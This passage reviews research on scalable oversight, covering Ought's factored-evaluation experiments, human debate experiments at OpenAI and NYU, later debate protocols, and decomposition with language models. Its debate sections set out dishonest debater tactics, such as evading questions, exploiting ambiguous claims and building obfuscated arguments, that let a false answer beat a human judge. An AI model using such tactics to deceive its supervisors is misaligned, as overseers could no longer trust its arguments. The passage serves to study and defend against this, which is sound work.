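The second expert has to produce the same drop with a quote of at most 200 characters. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. Ought counted the claim about the activists among these harder cases, but a short phrase from the review would have helped. Vishnevetsky calls one of the activists "a Stanford-trained former aid worker", so at least that one was not in high school. A judge who read this would have had good reason to doubt the claim about the others. The error could therefore be due as much to the choice of rebuttal as to the limit on its length.

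Some meaning is conveyed only by a whole passage, and this is the best candidate for a real limit of decomposition. Ought's example is a paragraph about a film whose heroine, Ruth, puts up with one small humiliation after another. An old racist gives her trouble at the nursing home where she works, a driver blows smoke at the cars behind him, and a stranger in a bar spoils the book she is reading. Anyone who reads the paragraph can tell that the critic likes the film, although the critic never says so. Someone who sees only the sentence about the traffic jam learns that the film has a traffic jam, but not that the critic likes the film.

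Ought listed indirect or ambiguous evidence as a cause in six of the 12 rejected true claims, and expected larger trees to help. That is plausible for some of the claims. One worker could note that the critic describes Ruth's troubles with sympathy, another that the details are vivid, and someone higher up could combine the notes. But a worker who sees only one sentence may not be able to tell sympathy from plain summary, and would then have nothing to pass up the tree. We can't tell from this experiment whether larger trees would help, because Ought also listed doubtful truth or badly built arguments as causes for five of the six claims.

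### What larger trees would demand

Ought hoped that a tree of depth 5 would eventually handle many more claims than a tree of depth 2, and that the same method would work for claims about whole collections of books. The weakest-link rule makes this difficult. If every step of a sound argument passes with probability p, and the steps are independent, then an argument with n steps passes with probability

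pⁿ

The arguments at depth 2 had 4.2 steps on average. Even if judges passed 90% of sound steps, only about 64% of sound arguments (0.9^4.2 ≈ 0.64) would be accepted. Ought found a recall of 0.42, which corresponds to judges passing about 81% of sound steps.

If every claim in a tree of depth 5 rests on three subclaims, until the bottom layer rests on quotes, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps. With p at 0.9, about three sound arguments in a million would pass. Judges would have to pass 99.6% of sound steps to accept 64% of sound arguments again, and 99.9% to accept nine out of ten.

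More steps don't automatically make the method better at catching false claims either. Take a false argument with a single bad step, which judges wrongly accept with probability e. It passes with probability pⁿ⁻¹ × e, and so sound arguments pass

pⁿ / (pⁿ⁻¹ × e) = p / e

times as often as flawed ones. The number of steps cancels out. If p is 0.9 and e is 0.3, sound arguments are three times as likely to pass whether there are four steps or 121, and the larger tree merely rejects far more of both. Depth therefore only helps if smaller steps are easier to judge, so that p rises or e falls. A comparison between depths 1 and 2 was a first test of exactly this, which is why it matters that the result was unclear.

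Taking a majority vote on each step is one way to raise p. If judges are right about sound steps 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of nine is right more than 99.9% of the time. A tree of 121 steps would then accept about 90% of sound arguments, but it would require 1,089 judgments per claim. People who read the same misleading step also tend to make the same mistake, as they did with the banned film, and a larger panel doesn't fix that. Among the published settings, the 50th percentile is the closest to a majority vote, and it had the lowest accuracy.

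The weakest-link rule could also change. Suppose an expert offers three separate pieces of evidence, each enough on its own to establish a claim. A person who found one of them weak would still accept the claim, but the claim would fail under the weakest-link rule, where extra evidence can only hurt. A better system might let experts mark which subclaims the argument needs, although a dishonest expert could abuse this by offering many weak subclaims in the hope that one gets through.

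### The flaws that Ought listed

Ought called the experiment exploratory and published a long list of its problems. The most important one for comparing depths was that the same expert wrote both the claim and the argument for it, and was told to choose claims that suited a tree of depth 2. The experts were Ought employees who knew what the experiment was for. Depth-2 judges at the top step could also see up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges saw 200 characters of supporting quotes. All of this should have favoured depth 2, but depth 2 still didn't clearly do better than depth 1. Next time, Ought wanted to have the claims chosen independently of the arguments and to give every judge the same amount of text.

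The judges sometimes knew more about the wider argument than the design allowed. Ought had a limited pool of people, and many of them judged several steps of the same tree. It tried to avoid this when assigning work, and it threw out judgments from people who said that what they had seen earlier had influenced them. A larger pool would have been a better solution. Ought also changed the instructions slightly while collecting judgments, though it didn't think this had affected the results.

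For a repeat, Ought planned to fix more of the analysis beforehand, including the settings. It wanted a second person to review each claim before anyone built a tree on it. Rebuttals would become claims with their own quotes and counter-rebuttals, which would address missing evidence but add steps. Ought suggested starting with a simpler subject than film criticism, such as arithmetic, where judges would have less reason to disagree. It also thought that depths 1 and 2 might be too similar to compare, and that a difference might only appear with deeper trees. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* announced the results on a forum, where a reader later commented that they didn't seem very conclusive and asked what had become of the further experiments.

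## Debate experiments with human judges

In Ought's movie-review experiment, each judge saw only one step of an argument, but someone still had to check every step. Debate needs much less checking because each debater can attack the step where they think the other's argument goes wrong, and the next round covers only that step. After a few rounds, the disagreement has narrowed to one small claim, and the judge decides the whole debate on that claim. In an argument with 121 steps in five layers, the judge would follow a single path of five steps.

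This works as well as checking everything if the debaters choose the path well. The opponent leads the judge to any mistake in the argument, and if the opponent can't find one, the judge assumes there is none. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for training AI systems and showed that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly a vast amount of time.

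Debate therefore shares HCH's assumption that a good answer can be justified in small steps a person can follow. HCH works through the whole tree of steps, whereas debate follows one branch and relies on the debaters to pick the right one. Experiments with human debaters can test whether they do.

### Physics questions at OpenAI

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019 with people in all the roles. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose an answer.

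The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful use of concepts but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight.) The team had also tried questions about texts, with judges who saw only short quotes, but preferred physics because the judges had to deal with unfamiliar concepts, as they would when supervising a system that knows more than they do.

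It was hard to find questions that smart judges would get wrong but debaters could answer correctly for reasons they could explain. A question about slinkies failed because nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation for the behavior shown in videos. Other questions turned out to be underspecified when someone tried to write the dishonest argument and found it quite reasonable.

The team first planned a conventional experiment in which many crowdworkers would read transcripts of free-form debates. The team would then compare their accuracy with that of people who had read nothing, or only one explanation of a right or wrong answer. Crowdworkers tended to rush, so the team tried better judges who could question the debaters. The method still didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate.

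The team then dropped the comparison and aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with an advantage for honesty that was obvious to everyone involved. From then on the researchers mostly tested the rules among themselves, looked for dishonest tactics that worked, changed the rules to stop them and tried again. They had also said that a negative result would ideally be a clearly stated problem that showed why debate can't work for some class of questions. Failing that, it could be one question with a dishonest strategy that reliably won.

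This approach finds problems quickly but gives little idea of how common they are. The team never reported how often its judges were right, so the evidence consists of particular arguments and the tactics behind them.

### New rules for each dishonest tactic

The dishonest debater's simplest tactic in free-form debates was to evade questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them or replying with new ones. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. The team introduced fixed rounds to prevent this. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims and list objections to the other side's claims. The next round is about one of those objections, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

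Once debaters had to commit to short claims, they began to exploit ambiguity. In a slightly expanded version of the write-up's example, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two more between 5 and 10. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the range does contain two primes, but 5 has been counted twice. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the range contains only one prime. The dishonest debater can wait to see which part the opponent attacks and then choose the meaning that defends it.

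The phrase "the iceberg's displacement" caused a similar problem in the physics debates, because it could refer to the ice alone or to the ice together with the air inside it. The debaters had 250 characters for an argument, which left little room to clarify which they meant.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent, taken at the moment the opponent made the claim. This copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debater will attack. If the debater asks whether "between" includes 5, the copy has to pick one meaning, and the honest debater can attack whichever part of the argument is false under that meaning. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

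People can't be copied, so human debaters imitated copying by returning to the earlier round and replaying the debate whenever an answer came as a surprise. The team thought cross-examination helped in practice. In theory, it extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

By December 2020, when Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on the later work, the rules covered several more problems:

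- Sometimes every claim was true but the argument as a whole was misleading. Debaters could now make the next round about whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer.
- A dishonest debater could stall by returning to the same question again and again. Choosing the next branch now cost a small part of the debater's score.
- If one debater honestly calls something 98% likely and the other calls it 99.99% likely, the exaggeration looks better 98% of the time. The team switched to a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes so heavily that honest probabilities do best on average.
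- Crowdworkers were often inattentive. The team now accepted only judges who answered five out of five questions on critical reasoning correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

One problem remained, which Barnes had met while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one jet would go further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where. Under the rules, an argument counts as correct if the opponent can't fault it.

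Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives a long argument with a few flawed steps, and both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are to blame. One of their examples concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Mathematicians can prove that it isn't prime, but nobody has managed to find its factors. In a slightly tidied version, the dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and argues:

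1. It has no prime factor between 2 and X.
2. It has no prime factor between X and the square root of the number.

The two claims together would prove the conclusion, because any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, and only one of them is below its square root, so exactly one of the claims is false. The dishonest debater picks X so that the smaller factor is equally likely to be on either side of X. The honest debater knows that one claim is wrong, but can only guess which.

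Whichever claim the honest debater attacks, the dishonest debater splits its range in two again. The chance that the honest debater is still on the branch with the factor after *n* such guesses is

1 / 2ⁿ

which is about 3% after five guesses and less than 0.1% after ten. The judge then has to decide whether there is a factor in one particular narrow range. There almost certainly isn't, so the dishonest debater wins.

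The same trick works without prime numbers. To defend any false statement F, a debater can pick a statement A that neither side can settle, and claim that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, the first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. An opponent who can't settle A doesn't know which claim to attack, and the dishonest debater can defend either one with another unsettled statement B.

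An argument about RSA-2048 might not fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that it is much easier to show that a number isn't prime than to factor it. Barnes and Christiano thought the physics arguments were harder to spot. In these, the dishonest debater picks a relevant-sounding claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. After doing this many times, they either end up defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying.

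A judge who distrusts every long argument that nobody can check may reject honest ones, because honest arguments can be just as long. Someone who knows physics well may see the answer to a problem at once but need dozens of steps to justify it to a layperson who doesn't share their intuitions. Two of the honest arguments the team wrote out had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree filled in. To win, the honest side often needed the judge to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

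Checking steps at random doesn't help a judge much when only a few are wrong. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge has to check 900 of them for a 90% chance of finding it. If the conclusion could only be false when at least 100 steps were wrong, about 22 checks would be enough. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument in a debate only if it was small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind. In complexity terms, the class of problems debate could handle shrank from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, which roughly covers problems whose proofs are short enough to write out and check directly.

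HCH has a related weakness. A person in the tree may split a question into sub-questions that the rest of the tree can't answer. Barnes and Christiano wrote in a reply to a reader that we can't always distinguish such a tree from one that splits the question well unless we expand the whole tree. This is evidence that checking only part of the tree may not be enough. It is not evidence against factored cognition as such, because the human-readable argument may well exist in both cases.

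Irving and others had warned years earlier that good play might require more computation than the debaters could manage. Barnes and Christiano said their only new observation was that people debating in ordinary language can frequently create this situation, in ways that are hard to tell from honest play. This observation comes from a small team working on a small set of physics questions. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, who might have found the mistakes.

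A reader also suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but the reasons for suspicion would be hard to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, but be unable to prove it to a judge.

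### Theoretical replies

Because the failure had been stated so precisely, theorists could try to design a game that avoids it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) set two requirements. The honest debater should not need to do much more work than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgments should stay fixed however long the problem is. In their example, a model drafts a contract and a person reads only a small, fixed number of its sentences. They proved that such debates are possible in several settings, including one where human judgments vary at random.

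Their method avoids obfuscation by not splitting the argument step by step. One debater has to write out the complete argument, down to steps a person could judge, so the opponent can point to the wrong step. A reader had proposed something similar in a comment on the 2020 post, and Barnes and Christiano had agreed that it would work for arguments short enough to write down.

For a large program, the debater would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) makes the difficulty more precise: an argument may be short when written in steps an AI system can check, while the version people can judge is too long for even the AI system to produce.

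Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) brought back the splitting of claims in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, but changed each side's role. A prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then choose one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

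Suppose Alice argues that RSA-2048 is prime by splitting the possible factors into four equally likely ranges and claiming that each is empty. Under the old rules, Bob would have had to say which range contained the factor. Now he can give each claim a probability of 75%, which is exactly right given what the two of them know. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so on average she gains nothing by disputing any of these probabilities. Her conclusion needs all four claims to be true, so it is poorly supported when each is only 75% likely.

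Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob, using an amount of computation comparable to Alice's, can win on average against a dishonest Alice even if her argument is obfuscated. But Bob can also defeat a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its subclaims. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore only holds if her argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't much affect the conclusion.

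If a conclusion needs 100 independent claims all to be true, it is about 90% likely when each claim is 99.9% likely, but only about 37% likely when each is 99% likely. An argument like this is unstable, and Alice would lose with it even if she were right. She needs only one stable argument, such as one based on many overlapping tests of a program instead of a single chain of reasoning about its code. But she may not be able to find a stable argument for some true claims. The honest physics arguments from 2020, in which the judge often had to be 99% sure of a single claim, may be examples of this.

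An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim separately. The theorem also assumes that the debaters play close to optimally, and it doesn't show whether training will produce such debaters.

Theorists are still working on the problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) lists obfuscated arguments among debate's limitations and studies efficient protocols with a single prover and no opponent. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites the OpenAI write-up and both later protocols.

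### Two reading experiments that found no benefit

Researchers at New York University also began with a negative result, but theirs didn't reveal a specific problem for theorists to work on. The researchers instead changed the experiment, and the new result partly reversed the first.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. Fourteen experienced freelance writers read the stories and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for their assigned answers, supported by one to three quotes. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was incorrect.

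The 194 judges were crowdworkers who had 90 seconds per question and could search the full story. Some also saw the quotes that the writers had picked for both answers, and others saw the quotes and the arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried readers and people who had read the whole story. On these questions, the judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotes, and 71.7% with quotes and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions, so the quotes helped and the arguments added nothing.

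The study was large enough to detect a benefit of several percentage points. The published data cover 1,472 questions, and three people judged each question in each condition. But the two arguments for a question were written independently, so neither could expose a weakness in the other. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey had decided to ignore the arguments because they didn't trust them. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might only help if the two sides could respond to each other.

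*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested this by having ten writers produce counter-arguments to the earlier arguments. One question asked what an alien ship was mainly concerned about. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaced the masters with bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong answer was that the masters were probably bounty hunters, since they wanted their captives in good condition. The counter-argument pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

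This time the judges were the best 16 of 32 freelancers in a pilot, and they had up to five minutes for each judgment. They could also abstain. Under the first bonus scheme it paid to answer when they were at least 60% sure, and under a later one when they were at least 75% sure. After reading everything in their condition, they answered as follows:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
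| 60% scheme, quotes only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% scheme, quotes and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% scheme, quotes only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% scheme, quotes and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant, and under the first scheme the arguments seemed to do slight harm. Bad writing probably wasn't the reason, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above seven out of ten on average for both sides, and most counter-arguments clearly responded to what they were supposed to rebut.

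### A third experiment with trained debaters

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) again used hard questions about science-fiction stories but changed almost everything else. The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student with experience in legal argument. They took turns as debaters and judges over about six months, and learned the right answer after each debate.

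The judge saw only the parts of the story that debaters chose to quote. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotes. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round carried a small penalty. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge talks to a single expert who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. They also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts, while keeping the judges human.

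| | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

Judges did ten percentage points better with human debate than with human consultancy, and they had to read less. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), with a rough 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. This assumes the sessions were independent, although some concerned the same story or question. The researchers also introduced consultancy only in June, four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of debaters changed in the meantime. Checks with partial controls supported the result.

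The size of the benefit also depends on how often consultants lie. Michael and colleagues chose to make consultants argue for the wrong answer 50% of the time, to represent a worst case of training a model on the approval of people who can't check its answers. Judges were wrong 40% of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer. Since they were right 74% of the time overall, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If only one consultant in ten had been dishonest, and the judges had behaved the same way, they would have been right about 85% of the time with a single consultant, as often as with debate.

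### Why the results differ

Michael and colleagues pointed to three differences from the earlier studies. Their debates had no fixed end, so a debater who lied always risked being exposed by the opponent in another round. Judges could ask for information they were missing. They also couldn't search the story, so they had to rely on the debaters, whereas judges in the earlier studies could ignore the arguments and look for the answer themselves.

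The comparison also changed, which may matter just as much. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help someone who already has the story and the best quotes from both sides. But each writer picked those quotes to win, so they are also a product of debate, and they did improve accuracy. Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposed experts are better than one who may be lying. Because the questions differ, the two answers could both be correct. The 2023 study had no group of judges who saw only the quotes from the longer debates, and such a group would have connected the two comparisons.

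The skill of the debaters probably mattered too. When GPT-4 debated under the same rules as the students, debate was no better than consultancy. GPT-4 used far fewer quotes, often repeated them and rarely engaged with the other side's points. So the longer format alone doesn't seem to be enough. The judges also had months of practice and feedback, unlike most of the crowdworkers in 2022. No experiment varied these factors separately, so we can't say how much each contributed.

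The judges were wrong in about 24 of the human debates. In 46% of these, the honest debater did not use important evidence, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could reply. Michael and colleagues inferred that better debaters and a rule against stopping early would raise accuracy further, though they acknowledged that dishonest debaters would improve as well.

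Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in these debates. This is limited reassurance, because mistakes are harder for a dishonest debater to hide in debates about reading-comprehension questions. Both sides have read the whole story, and a short quote can often settle a disputed point. The physics debaters at OpenAI had no text to quote, and they were deliberately looking for tricks that would break the rules.

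The two groups also had different standards for success. An accuracy of 84% was a clear improvement on consultancy, but it would have missed OpenAI's target of more than 90%. That target would have been hard to reach here, since Michael and colleagues estimated that flaws in the questions limited even perfect judges to about 92.5%. OpenAI's team set it so high because a model trained to win debates will keep using any dishonest strategy that works. Michael and colleagues accepted that their student debaters might have missed such strategies.

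## Decomposition with language models in place of people

After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers could give sub-tasks to a language model instead of a volunteer. In 2022 Ought said its own work with models aimed for sub-tasks that are "easier to perform and evaluate". These are separate claims, and an experiment can support either one alone. Easier to perform means that the system gives more right answers, and easier to evaluate means that someone weaker than the system can tell whether an answer is right. Iterated amplification needs the gain in performance to get started, but a person supervising an untrusted model also needs to be able to check its work. Most experiments with models have measured only performance, using tasks where the researchers already had the answers.

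### Arithmetic with GPT-3

EleutherAI, an open research group, gave GPT-3 expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. In the direct version, the prompt contained ten solved examples that showed only the problem and the answer. In the step-by-step version, the examples also showed every intermediate line, and GPT-3 wrote out its own lines before answering. A longer text also gives the model more computation, so a third version padded the direct prompt with spaces to the same length. The accuracy was:

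| Depth of nesting | Step by step | Direct | Direct, padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 13.90% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 2.75% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 1.45% |

Writing out the steps helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell quickly as depth increased. At depth 3, 46% of the responses were malformed, often because the brackets didn't balance, and about 80% of the steps in the remaining responses were wrong. This was only a partial test of factored cognition, since GPT-3's context included the whole problem and all its earlier lines.

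EleutherAI's other arithmetic test was closer to HCH. It defined a chain of functions, each calling the previous one twice, so the work roughly doubled with every level. GPT-3 first listed the function values it needed, then further calls to GPT-3 computed them and another combined them. Accuracy with this method was 22.0%, 5.7% and 0.9% at depths 1, 2 and 3, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and 0% when GPT-3 answered directly.

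In both tests the expression itself shows how to split the problem. EleutherAI also tried multiple-choice word problems, where the solver has to work out which calculations to do. GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5%, with or without worked examples, while guessing among the five answers would have scored 20%. EleutherAI suspected that the data were too noisy and that the worked examples left out the step of turning the story into a calculation.

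### Books and medical papers

OpenAI tried a more natural task, summarising whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to do this, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. A fixed program cut each book into chunks. The model summarised the chunks, then summarised groups of these summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. For books with hundreds of thousands of words, this took three rounds of combining summaries.

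Each call depended on earlier ones. Passages late in a novel make little sense to someone who hasn't read the beginning, so each call also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. Even so, the summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books, and they often left out important details or missed the broader context. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir, from a version trained only to imitate people, mentions a woman called Laura whose cancer has spread to her bones, then moves on to policy in the Middle East. The detail probably stood out in its own passage but is odd in a summary of the whole book.

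The project did make supervision cheaper. The people who compared summaries for training didn't have to read the books, and Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the data without decomposition would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. Someone could also trace a suspicious fact in a summary down the tree to the original text. Omissions are harder to catch, because a person who reads only the lower summaries can't notice that one of them left out a plot development. The judges in Ought's movie-review experiment had the same trouble with missing evidence.

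Ought itself used models to answer questions about scientific papers. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) started with the method used in Elicit, Ought's research assistant. That method picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant and answered from that paragraph alone. When an answer was wrong, the developers inspected a record of every call, found the step that had failed and split or rewrote it.

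One task was to determine whether a medical trial had used a placebo. The developers wrote a decomposition that followed their own reasoning, with steps to list the groups in the trial, describe each one, and ask whether any looked like a placebo group. They also had the model answer the question separately for each paragraph and combined the results. Accuracy on 48 trials rose from 71% to 98%. Almost all of the gain came from questioning each paragraph separately, and very little from the steps that copied human reasoning. A simple program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94%, two trials fewer.

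Decomposition helped more on harder questions. The model described the placebo correctly in 65% of 20 trials, up from 25% without decomposition, while the keyword program did so in 10%. Accuracy rose from 53% to 70% on questions about participants' adherence to treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about papers in language processing. But in one version, adding a step that reread the selected paragraphs and discarded the unnecessary ones lowered accuracy on the adherence question from 61% to 54%.

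Reppert and colleagues called this work supervision of the reasoning process, but the supervisors always had the correct answers, so they knew which answers were wrong and which records to inspect. The experiment showed that people can repair a readable process once they know it has failed. It didn't test whether they would notice the failure by reading the steps.

### A million steps and a vote

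By 2025, researchers could run far longer chains. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models asked to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks and almost always failed with more. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, to solve the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake.

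Meyerson and colleagues wrote the decomposition. Each call had to make one move and write down the resulting position. Its prompt contained the position of the disks, the previous move and the strategy for solving the puzzle, but nothing about the rest of the chain. They supplied the strategy because they wanted to test whether models can carry out clear instructions, not whether models can think of a plan.

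The system asked for each move several times and kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose a call gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The new series ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, and it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. So the right answer wins with probability

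1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.99, each additional vote of lead makes an error about 99 times less likely:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of error per move | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The last row used only about four calls per move. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was much lower than one in 100, so a lead of three votes was enough. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a chain a thousand times longer needs only a few more votes per step. This looks like an answer to the weakest-link problem, which made Ought's larger trees of arguments seem hopeless.

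The method depends on small steps. A call that had to make 1,000 moves, each with the same p of 0.99, would get all of them right only about once in 23,000 tries, and no reasonable number of votes would help. The steps also need answers that are clearly right or wrong. Meyerson and colleagues counted two votes as agreeing only if they were identical, which works for answers like "move disk 3 to peg 2". Two people who explain in different words why a critic liked a film may agree completely, but someone would have to decide whether they do before counting their votes. If experts disagree about the right answer, a large lead in votes may only measure which opinion is more common.

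### Mistakes that every call makes

Voting also fails if the calls share a mistake. If each call has a 40% chance of being right on some step, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to less than 2%. High average accuracy doesn't prevent this. In a chain of 195 steps, a model could be right 99.99% of the time on 194 of them and 40% of the time on the other, for an average of 99.7%, and the chain would still usually fail.

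Meyerson and colleagues checked whether independent runs made the same mistakes. In a preliminary test of 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both of two runs. In the full run, though, some moves had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning, and this removed some of the shared mistakes.

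Decomposition worked much less well on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue pieces start at opposite ends of a row with one empty space between them and have to swap sides. With *n* pieces of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 13 of each need only 195. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, again supplied the strategy and gave each call only the current position. At *n* = 11, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 14% of the time without voting and 76% with voting that required a three-vote lead. With voting, its success rate fell to 16% at *n* = 12 and zero at *n* = 13.

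Most steps were nearly free of errors, but on a few, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. On those steps, it usually picked a legal, sensible move but left one piece out of a long row of identical pieces when it wrote down the new position. The next call had no history, so it could not recover the missing piece. The bug in Ought's longest relay chain reached the last player in much the same way.

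Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by giving the calls more context. When the votes for a move disagreed, the model predicted eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it, and the system compared the overlapping predictions. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle 100%, 56% and 76% of the time at *n* = 11, 12 and 13, using about four to five times as many tokens as simple voting. Isolating the steps had generally worked better than letting the model write out a long solution, but isolating them completely made some mistakes permanent.

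The difficult steps also differed between models, which suggests that a mixture of models would share fewer mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) supports this for some tasks. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, a model of the same size from another family detected errors as well as a much stronger model did. On open-ended factual questions, the stronger model was better, presumably because it could answer questions that the weaker one couldn't.

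### Models that write their own decomposition

People chose how to split the work in all of the successful experiments so far. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) left most of this choice to the model. Their system stores a long text as a variable in a programming environment. The main model starts with only the question and a brief description of the text, such as its length and first few words. It then writes code that reads parts of the text, cuts it up and sends pieces to further model calls. Each call gets whatever the code passes to it.

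The most useful comparison is with a version that had the same programming environment but couldn't make sub-calls. It separates the benefit of splitting up the reading from the benefit of keeping a huge text out of the prompt. With GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls, the scores were:

| | Questions about code | Research across 1,000 documents | Counting labelled questions | Comparing pairs of questions |
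|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Environment, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Best other GPT-5 system | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 28.4 |

On the first two tasks, nearly all the improvement came from the environment, and an ordinary coding assistant with the text in a file did slightly better than the recursive system. GPT-5 alone scored zero on the document task because the documents didn't fit in its prompt, so it is a weak baseline there. Sub-calls helped on the last two tasks, where the answer depends on nearly every line or pair of lines. These tasks had only 50 and 20 questions, but the gain on the pairs task is too large to dismiss.

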